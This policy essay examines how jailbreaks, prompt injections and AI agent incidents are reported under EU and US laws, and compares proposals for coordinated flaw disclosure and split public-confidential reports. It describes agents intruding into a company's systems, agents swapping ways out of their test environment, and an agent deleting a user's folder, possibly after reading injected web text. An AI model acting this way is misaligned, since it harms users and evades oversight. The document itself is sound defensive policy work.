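Under the EU AI Act, an AI failure that seriously injures even one person counts as a reportable incident. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets deadlines in days for reporting "without undue delay". According to The Next Web, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, counted from when they become aware of it.

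The word "indirectly" should cover many attacks that use a jailbreak, since the chatbot need not cause the harm by itself. But the developer first has to find out that its model was involved, and a hospital whose computers are disabled by malware usually can't tell which chatbot, if any, helped write the malware.

The American and European definitions would treat the Hugging Face intrusion differently. Agents broke into a company's systems without human direction, which resembles the autonomous cyberattack in California's definition, but there is no sign of damage near $1 billion or of any injury. California would therefore not require developers to report a similar event unless the deception trigger applied. The intrusion fits the European code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fairly well. An event can still attract an investigation if it meets no reporting definition. According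 to The Next Web, California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the intrusion, and 15 states have demanded that evidence be kept.

### Actively exploited vulnerabilities

The CRA's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Most of the law's other obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11 2026* (2026) states that the reporting duties also cover products already on the market.

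Under the law, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited once there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it against a system without the owner's permission. Each part of this definition affects whether a jailbreak qualifies.

A researcher who tests a jailbreak in good faith isn't a malicious actor, so her report alone doesn't trigger the reporting requirement. If a criminal uses the jailbreak on a company's hosted chatbot, the definition is met because the company owns the system and hasn't given permission. If he instead downloads an open-weight model and jailbreaks it on his own laptop, he owns the system, and the definition doesn't seem to cover him.

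The CRA also leaves unclear whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. One of its recitals, reproduced by Springlex (2024), names data poisoning and adversarial attacks as vulnerabilities specific to AI, in a passage about unauthorised attempts to alter a system's use, behaviour or performance. A jailbreak alters a model's behaviour, so the passage could cover it. But the passage deals with high-risk AI systems, and recitals guide the reading of a law without creating duties. A company that calls jailbreaks a model safety issue could argue that they fall outside the CRA.

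A different problem is that the word "malicious" is hard to apply to AI agents. If something like the Hugging Face intrusion happened now, the maker of the exploited software would have good evidence that something had used the vulnerability without permission, but might need to ask a lawyer whether an agent cheating on a test is a malicious actor. Reporting would be the cautious choice, since the vulnerability is just as dangerous either way.

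### Whether an AI model is a covered product

The CRA covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software, including components sold separately, that can connect to a device or network. Lewis Silkin quotes the Commission's non-binding July guidance that this can include standalone software such as apps.

Reporting laws apply less clearly to hosted models. The recitals in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) cover remote processing only if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. Their example, a phone app that depends on a service built by the same manufacturer, fits a chatbot app quite well. The law excludes websites that don't support a product's functions, and a separate EU directive applies to cloud services. So a jailbreak could be reportable when criminals use it through a company's phone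 app but not when they type the same words into its website.

Taylor Wessing (2025) takes a broader view, and gives recruiting software that runs on a cloud platform and exchanges data with company databases as an example of a covered product. This example is hard to reconcile with the recitals unless the customer also installs something, and regulators will probably have to settle whether such software is covered.

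The reporting duty often falls on a different company from the one that trained the model. CMS's *AI in every product the 24 hour reporting duty included* explains that any business that builds a model into its own product and sells that product under its own name is a manufacturer under the CRA. With a commercial model, CMS expects the vulnerability to arise in the integration, typically through prompt injection in the documents or emails that the product reads, and the firm selling the product then has to report it. The model's developer may have nothing to report, even if the model is easily misled in every product that uses it, because the CRA's recitals exclude cloud services for which the product's manufacturer isn't responsible.

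### The CRA's clock

The duty to report starts when the manufacturer becomes aware. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) notes that a customer complaint or a newspaper article can trigger this duty, as can a report from the manufacturer's own engineers. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems.

Suppose a company learns at 9 a.m. on 1 October that criminals are using a jailbreak through its app. If the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, an early warning is due by 9 a.m. on 2 October and a full notification by 9 a.m. on 4 October. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, so if the company deploys a new classifier on 20 October, it has until 3 November.

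That last deadline doesn't account for partial fixes. A classifier that blocks the reported wording but not a rewritten version might not count as a corrective measure, in which case the 14 days would never start. For severe security incidents, the other trigger for reporting under the CRA, the final report is due within a month.

The company files one notification on a platform run by ENISA. The national response team that receives it normally passes it on to its counterparts in every EU country where the product is available. In exceptional circumstances the team may delay this, for example at the manufacturer's request when the information is sensitive (regulation reproduced in Springlex, 2026). One ground for delay is that a fix should be ready soon, but if no effective mitigation arrives within 72 hours, the team has to share the notification (Springlex, 2026). This is in effect a three-day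 embargo among governments, much shorter than the 45 days CERT/CC waits before telling the public.

### The federal clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the National Security Agency, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Its task is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check any that are found and help distribute patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

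The order sets no reporting trigger or deadline for the clearinghouse and no rule on what it must keep secret. Its wording also splits cases like the Fable 5 jailbreak awkwardly, because the software vulnerabilities the model found belong in the clearinghouse, but the prompting method used to find them does not obviously belong there. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks anyway, and officials could accept such reports without a change to the order.

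The order does not require companies to report AI incidents to the federal government, though OpenAI is preparing proposals for such a requirement. If the federal government adopts a standard, both state laws let companies follow it instead of the state's rule, once the state office finds the federal requirements at least substantially equivalent. New York would still ask for copies of the reports.

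### Three cases

The three cases below test the definitions on one company, whose chatbot is available as a phone app in Europe and America. In the first, a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that nobody has used to do harm. In the second, a criminal uses that jailbreak to write malware and attacks a hospital, and three patients suffer serious harm. In the third, which is modeled on the wiki incident, the company's agents post on a stranger's website and cause no measurable harm.

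| Case | California and New York | EU AI Act and code | Cyber Resilience Act | US clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused jailbreak | Not reportable; no harm has occurred and the model has deceived nobody | Not reportable; no serious harm | Not reportable; no malicious actor has exploited it | Outside its stated task |
| Jailbreak used against a hospital | Probably not reportable; too few victims, and a person directed the attack | Reportable once the company learns of its model's role | Probably reportable, if a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability | Could take the flaws in the hospital's software |
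| Agents post on an outside website | Reportable only if they deceived the developer in a way that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk | Fits no category cleanly | Not reportable; the agents exploited no vulnerability | Nothing to submit |

No law requires an unused jailbreak to be reported, so disclosure depends entirely on the company's voluntary programmes. A private warning would do the most good in this case, because attackers don't yet know the method. The US government relied on export controls to respond to the Fable 5 jailbreak in June, and neither state's definition would have required Anthropic to report that finding.

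The website case also falls outside the reporting rules unless the deception trigger applies. Agents that post on a public page are not obviously deceiving anyone, although agents that use the page to exchange ways out of their test environment come closer. The Next Web argues that the European code also fails to cover misalignment that involves no security incident or measurable harm. New York's original bill, which referred to alarming behaviour, might have covered such cases.

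The hospital attack could fall under two European laws at once. The company would have to warn a national response team of the vulnerability within 24 hours under the CRA and send the AI Office an incident report within days under the code, with each deadline running from the moment it knew enough. Taylor Wessing explains that a product meeting the CRA's security requirements can also satisfy the AI Act's, but this applies to product design, not reporting. ENISA's *CRA SRP Factsheet* (2026) says a company will report only once to all relevant authorities, but the Commission lists ENISA and the response teams as recipients, not the AI Office.

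If the criminal had instead used the jailbreak to get expert help with a biological weapon that killed 60 people, California and New York would require reports as well. The flaw in the model would be the same as in the first case, where nobody has to report anything.

Incident laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, with the deception trigger as the exception. Vulnerability laws can apply before serious harm, though the CRA's reporting duty begins only once an attacker has succeeded. A CRA report can therefore arrive before an AI Act report, but neither is due while only the finder knows about the vulnerability. From December 2027 the CRA will also require manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited, without requiring them to report these to the authorities.

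### Why the triggers are narrow

California's legislature said in the bill that it wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, and to balance the technology's benefits against material risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with transparency and collecting evidence for later regulation, without halting a technology that many people think is economically important. A high threshold also keeps the workload manageable, since an emergency office could do little with thousands of reports of minor problems such as rude chatbot replies.

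The weakness of this argument is that the threshold produces very little evidence. An office that hears only about deaths, injuries, billion-dollar losses and a narrow class of deception may have nothing to put in its first annual summaries. Aviation regulators learn a lot from events short of a crash, because pilots may also report potential deficiencies. The legislature also wanted timely reports so that the government could respond if dangerous capabilities emerge, and warnings before the harm would serve that purpose better. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* supports alerting governments to critical incidents, but it gives harm resulting from unauthorised access as an example, and the duty to report usually starts only once harm has occurred.

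Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce told reporters after the wiki incident that AI should meet the standards applied to other high-risk scientific research. That would probably mean reporting near misses. Lawmakers could also lower the threshold for private reports without lowering it for public ones, because a confidential report to a regulator about an unused jailbreak helps attackers only if it leaks.

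### Reportable does not mean public

California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its Public Records Act because, according to the legislature, the information could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". New York has a similar exemption that also covers copies the office sends to other government bodies. Officials in both states may pass reports to other authorities, but California officials must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

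Leaks are a concern. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) calls the CRA platform an "extraordinary target" because it will hold a constantly updated list of exploited flaws, often without patches. Confidential filing may also make companies more candid if they fear that a record will end up in a lawsuit.

The state exemptions cover the whole report, so the cause of an accident stays as secret as the text of a jailbreak, even though the cause could help other developers and the text would mainly help attackers. California's law is more precise about the safety documents that developers publish. Developers may redact information whose release would harm security, but they must describe the redaction, justify it as far as they can, and keep the original for five years.

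The public instead gets anonymised and aggregated summaries. An incident that California's office reviews in February 2027 would appear in the next annual summary, perhaps eleven months later, without the developer's name. Only a few companies train models this large, so a summary detailed enough to be useful might identify the developer, and officials may leave those details out.

The United States is more open than the EU about exploited vulnerabilities. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares the EU's actively exploited vulnerabilities with the US category of "known exploited vulnerabilities," which CISA lists on a public website. Publishing the list carries little risk because each entry already has a CVE number and a remedy, so defenders learn what to repair first and attackers learn little new. Jailbreaks usually have neither a CVE number nor a remedy.

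The state exemptions restrict only what officials release. A company that has filed a report with California can still immediately publish its own account or warn its competitors. But filing doesn't oblige it to do either, so it can meet its legal duty without telling other developers whose models have the same flaw.

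## Ways to split one finding between open and confidential reporting

Since 2024, several groups have proposed voluntary procedures that go further than these laws. Most of these procedures try to avoid making the finder choose between "incident" and "vulnerability" before anyone has investigated the flaw.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure

In software, one definition of a vulnerability applies to every product. Coordinated flaw disclosure, a framework that Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead defines flaws separately for each system, based on an extended model card written by the developer. In the card, the developer describes the system's intent, with measurable targets where possible, and its scope, which is mainly a list of known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within the next year.

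One of the sample cards describes a malware detector that wrongly flags one harmless file in 1,000 and misses one malicious file in ten. A customer who finds that it misses three in ten has found a flaw, whether or not an attacker was involved.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The finder submits one or more inputs, with the outputs that the system should not have produced, and argues that they contradict the card.
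2. The vendor checks that the samples support the claim.
3. The vendor decides whether the behaviour breaks the card. It can also reject the report because the samples are biased.
4. The finder can appeal against a rejection to an independent panel, which can examine the vendor's confidential data and settle the matter without a public fight.

Two further parts deal with changes over time. Software re-runs the finder's samples to confirm the flaw, keeps them, and tests later versions of the model for the same flaw. A "common use" clause requires the developer to extend the card when enough people use the model in a way the developer didn't plan for. If many people consult a chatbot about the law, for example, its developer could not dismiss reports of invented court judgments on the grounds that the card never mentioned legal advice.

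The main weakness is that the developer writes the card. One sample scope statement describes a language model with no protections and puts prompt injections out of scope. That is fair for a raw model that other companies will build on, but a chatbot company could use similar wording to exclude jailbreaks. The framework also sets no embargo period. Cattell and colleagues cite the 90 days that researchers gave OpenAI in 2023 as good practice, but they pay much more attention to whether something is a flaw than to who may read about it. The 2024 DEF CON trial didn't address this, because its organisers planned to make all the data public.

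### A standard report and a coordination centre

Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* summarises a 2025 paper by 34 authors that focuses on the report itself. Each report identifies the system, gives the time of the failure, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it breaks. Tags help the recipient decide what to fix first.

For flaws in a model's output, the finder should also say how often relevant prompts produce the unwanted output. This rate is useful only if the finder explains which prompts were relevant, because ordinary prompts estimate p, the failure rate in everyday use, while prompts chosen to cause the failure estimate q. More attempts give a more precise estimate. If a jailbreak works in 12 of 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. With 120 successes in 200 attempts, the range narrows to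 53% to 67%.

The paper also proposes an AI Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including model developers, data providers, hosting services and app makers. It would tell the public last, after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and handle requests to extend it. CERT/CC does similar work for software, but deciding whom to warn is harder for AI. Companies often build models into their products without telling the public, so the centre may not know who is affected.

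### FLARE-AI

Longpre, Zhu and others surveyed existing reporting channels and then built FLARE-AI, a form that puts part of this plan into practice. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the form's release on 1 July.

Reporters go through eight steps. In the first, they answer questions about past harm, bad intent and child sexual abuse material. The answers about harm and intent combine to give four types of report.

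| Has it already caused harm? | Could someone with bad intent use it? | Type of report |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Real-world incident |
| Yes | Yes | Security incident |
| No | Yes | Vulnerability |
| No | No | Hazard |

The second step covers optional contact details and the affected system. Later questions depend on the earlier answers, so only people who think the flaw could help an attacker have to answer questions about attackers. Six fields are compulsory, and a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30. In the last step the reporter downloads the report and chooses who should receive it, and the site suggests recipients based on the answers.

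The design includes a form of split reporting. As Longpre and colleagues describe its access rules, developers receive the full technical details and incident databases receive only public information. A finder can therefore reach both with one submission.

Much of this was still a plan at launch, when Zhu and colleagues called the site a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them. One connection is to CERT/CC, whose staff will review reports sent through FLARE-AI and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notices. This could help a finder whose jailbreak OpenAI's CVE policy excludes, although CERT/CC would still have to decide that a CVE number was appropriate.

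The evidence that FLARE-AI works predates its launch. Security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier, and their complaints led the designers to clarify terms and add "unknown" as an answer to some technical questions. There appear to be no published figures on how many reports people have sent since July, or whether vendors acted on them. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates and coordination to future research. They also note that FLARE-AI does not prepare reports for regulators, so a company with a legal duty to report would still have to file separately.

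### Separate tracks or one clearinghouse

In *Building Trust*, written for the software company Red Hat, Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) propose that security flaws go through the existing CVE system and that a neutral committee give safety hazards a separate number. They argue that the two need different expertise. A security weakness is already in the model when somebody finds it, whereas people's view of what is harmful can change years after release. They borrow the extended model card and the appeals panel from Cattell and colleagues, and their definition of a hazard is almost the same as the earlier paper's definition of a flaw.

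A universal jailbreak would fall under both the security track and the hazard track. Sidhpurwala and colleagues say a model has lost confidentiality, and so has a security flaw, when it reveals information that could cause widespread damage and isn't generally available. A jailbreak that gets a user unpublished details of a weapon would therefore qualify for a CVE number. If the same technique produces hateful text, the result looks like a hazard. Once the developer or panel accepts a hazard, it goes into a public database and the developer issues an advisory. The paper describes no embargo for that track, so the public record could reveal the technique that the security track was keeping confidential.

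The OECD.AI post, *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, would allow either one extended form or two parallel processes, but it doesn't say who would decide to move a case from safety to security. Moving a case also works only if the sensitive details are still private, so it is too late if the first report has already put an agent's complete log online.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a single clearinghouse for jailbreaks, run by an independent organisation. It would check the identity of submitters, grade every report on a common scale, and tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would get a limited embargo to make repairs. Afterwards the clearinghouse would help finders publish, pay them from a fund that the developers support, and release aggregate figures on how often people jailbreak each model, how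 severe the findings are and how long repairs take.

Telling everyone at once would have been better than in the 2025 case, when X heard about the jailbreaks 33 days after the first five companies. Identity checks are a harder choice. They make sense when a submission may contain instructions for a weapon, but Longpre and Appel want finders to be able to report anonymously, and some jailbreakers already avoid the companies' programmes because of their conditions.

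No existing body does this job. The US government's new clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle according to Cybersecurity Dive, deals with flaws in ordinary software.

| Proposal | Who sorts a report first | Who settles a dispute | When the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated flaw disclosure | The vendor, using the model card | An independent panel | No fixed time |
| Disclosure Coordination Center | The centre | Not specified | After a delay set by the centre |
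| FLARE-AI | The reporter, with two questions | Left to the recipients | Depends on the reporter and recipients |
| Red Hat's two tracks | The developer, if the type is unclear | The CVE programme or a hazard panel | Hazards once accepted; security flaws under the developer's policy |
| Jailbreak clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse's common scale | After a limited embargo |

### A split report for a universal jailbreak

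Suppose the researcher with a universal jailbreak for six companies' chatbots avoids the reward programmes and writes a two-part report. The division below combines features of several proposals, and the time limit comes from CERT/CC.

| Part of the finding | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak exists and produces detailed help with weapons and cyberattacks | The public | At once |
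| The products affected | The public | At once, with a possible exception for a well-defended one |
| How the method works, and how often | The six developers and CERT/CC | At once; the public gets an outline after the embargo |
| Exact prompts and harmful answers | The six developers and CERT/CC, by a secure route | At once; never published |

The embargo ends when all six companies have a fix that passes a new test, or after 45 days. It ends early if attackers are already using the method widely. Each company's response and repair time then becomes public too.

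The immediate notice would tell the public about sensitive flaws sooner than the proposals would. Longpre and Appel would tell the public only after a delay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let finders describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or the embargo ends, but would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential.

Their caution makes sense because an attacker who reads that a universal jailbreak exists learns that a search can succeed. An attacker would learn little from this about Grok 4.5, since FAR.AI's random search easily found universal jailbreaks for it. But the same search found none for Claude Fable 5, so news that one exists could persuade a skilled attacker to keep looking. The researcher could leave such a product out of the first notice and add it after the fix.

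The notice's benefits are also fairly modest. Users can't fix a hosted chatbot, and a jailbreak doesn't normally harm the person using it. But a seventh developer could see the notice and ask CERT/CC for the details, and officials would know that six companies had a problem to fix. If the companies object strongly, the researcher could delay the notice by a few weeks without losing much.

### A split report for a file-deleting agent

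Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to tidy a project, and it deletes a folder she needed. She has the agent's log, which includes the text of a web page the agent read shortly before the deletion.

She can easily answer FLARE-AI's first question because harm has occurred. The second is difficult because she doesn't know whether the web page caused the deletion or whether someone else could do it again. If she answers no, she skips the questions about attackers and the case proceeds as an ordinary incident. Answering yes when in doubt would be safer because it keeps a security review open.

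| Part of the finding | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted files without permission, and which product and version did it | The public | At once |
| How users can protect themselves, for example with backups and narrower permissions | The public | At once |
| The complete log, including the web page | The model's developer, the company selling the agent, and the maker of the file tool | At once; public only after a test |

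The immediate notice matters a great deal here because it lets other users protect their files that day. It is of very little use to an attacker if it leaves out the text that came before the deletion.

The log should stay under embargo until the developer has tested whether an outsider could cause the deletion. The developer could replay the task 200 times with the web page and 200 times without it. If the agent deletes the folder three times in each set, the page probably made no difference, and the programmer can publish the log after removing private information. If it deletes the folder 90 times with the page and three times without it, anyone who can put similar text in front of the agent can probably cause the same damage. In that case, the public notice stays up, but the page's text needs the same protection as a jailbreak prompt.

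The developer should have a deadline for the test, perhaps two weeks. Otherwise it could keep the log private by never running the test. A negative result wouldn't prove that the behaviour can't be exploited, because another page might still trigger it, but it would remove the reason for protecting this page.

### Describing a flaw without giving away the method

Split reports work only if the public part is useful by itself. Users mainly need to know the failure's effect and how to protect themselves, while officials need to know its severity and the repair time. Neither group needs the method for reproducing the failure. Other developers often need it to test their own models, but they can receive it privately.

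A jailbreak's mechanism belongs in the confidential part along with the exact prompt, because the mechanism can still work after the original wording is blocked. This is stricter than CERT/CC's practice in 2025.

The division is also easy to get wrong. The sample report in the FLARE-AI paper concerns a known attack that extracted part of a commercial model. Its general description, the most natural field to make public, names the product features that the attack relied on. This does no harm here because other researchers had already published the attack, but someone reporting a new attack would need to write two descriptions, one of them for the public. One of FLARE-AI's file formats also includes a complete copy of the original answers, which someone would have to remove before sending the file to a public database.

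Private distribution is risky too, since any recipient could leak the method. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six recipients and 45% with 60. Reporters will eventually be able to choose from dozens of recipients on FLARE-AI, and it would be unwise to send a new jailbreak to all of them. A coordinator could instead send most developers a short warning and share the method only with those who confirm that they run an affected model.

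### Disputed classifications

A split report would make a disagreement like the one between DeepSeek and CERT/CC in 2025 matter less. Both sides could accept that the jailbreak worked, publish that fact, and argue only about how long to keep the method confidential.

When a report could belong to either track, Red Hat's proposal lets the developer decide first, though the developer has the most to gain from a mild label. The finder can appeal to the CVE programme about a security flaw or to the panel about a hazard, but the paper names nobody to decide whether the finding is a flaw or a hazard.

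The panel that Cattell and colleagues propose is the best candidate to decide whether an outsider could exploit the flaw, because it is independent and can see the vendor's evidence. This would be an additional task, since in their design the panel rules on whether the behaviour breaks the model card. They expect finders and vendors to resolve the vast majority of cases without the panel, which is plausible if the vendor accepts jailbreak reports in principle. If a vendor excludes jailbreaks altogether, every finder of one has a reason to appeal, and the panel could soon be overloaded.

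Barton-Cooper and Gleave add a useful safeguard for companies that still grade reports themselves. An independent expert would hear appeals, and a company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval. Published totals would include how often it did so. Outsiders could then spot a company that regularly rates findings too low, without learning how any of the jailbreaks work.

### Keeping unfixed flaws in one place

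A single collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and FLARE-AI avoids some of it by not storing reports centrally. Reporters can create and download a report on their computers and decide whether to send it. This protects FLARE-AI more than the information, because copies still accumulate at CERT/CC and in developers' systems, as they do today.

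Some of the other proposals would increase the risk. Automatic verification under coordinated flaw disclosure requires somebody to keep the inputs that caused each failure so that software can rerun them. The clearinghouse might also host shared collections of jailbreaks for training safety classifiers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave specify secure hosting but don't describe the security measures.

Such collections are probably still worth having, since developers need examples to build good filters. But the organisation that publishes notices and totals doesn't need to hold the methods. Developers could keep the prompts for their own products and run the tests themselves, while an outside panel checks a sample of the results. Anyone who broke into the public registry would then find mostly information that was already public or soon to be.

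### When no fix arrives

Even if a company tries a blocked jailbreak 100 times and it always fails, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would allow up to 300 successes a day at 10,000 attempts a day. So before the test, a coordinator should decide how low the rate has to be and how many attempts the company must make, including attempts with rewritten versions of the jailbreak.

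Some flaws will not pass any reasonable test by the deadline. Longpre and Appel would let the centre consider an extension. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't want vendors to be able to suppress a finding indefinitely, and would allow a general account once the embargo expires, even without a fix. Under coordinated flaw disclosure, a developer can list the problem in its model card as one it cannot fix. That is reasonable for the file-deleting agent, because customers learn not to trust it with important files. But listing a jailbreak this way has the drawback that later reports of the same technique would be out of scope.

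A fixed deadline does not have to apply to the whole report. After 45 days, the researcher could name the companies that had not fixed their products and publish the dates she told them, but keep the mechanism confidential for as long as releasing it would mostly help attackers. This would put pressure on the companies without exposing the public to the jailbreak. The approach would be less effective for an open-weight model because old copies stay in use, but the researcher could still warn the companies running those copies, which could add their own filters.
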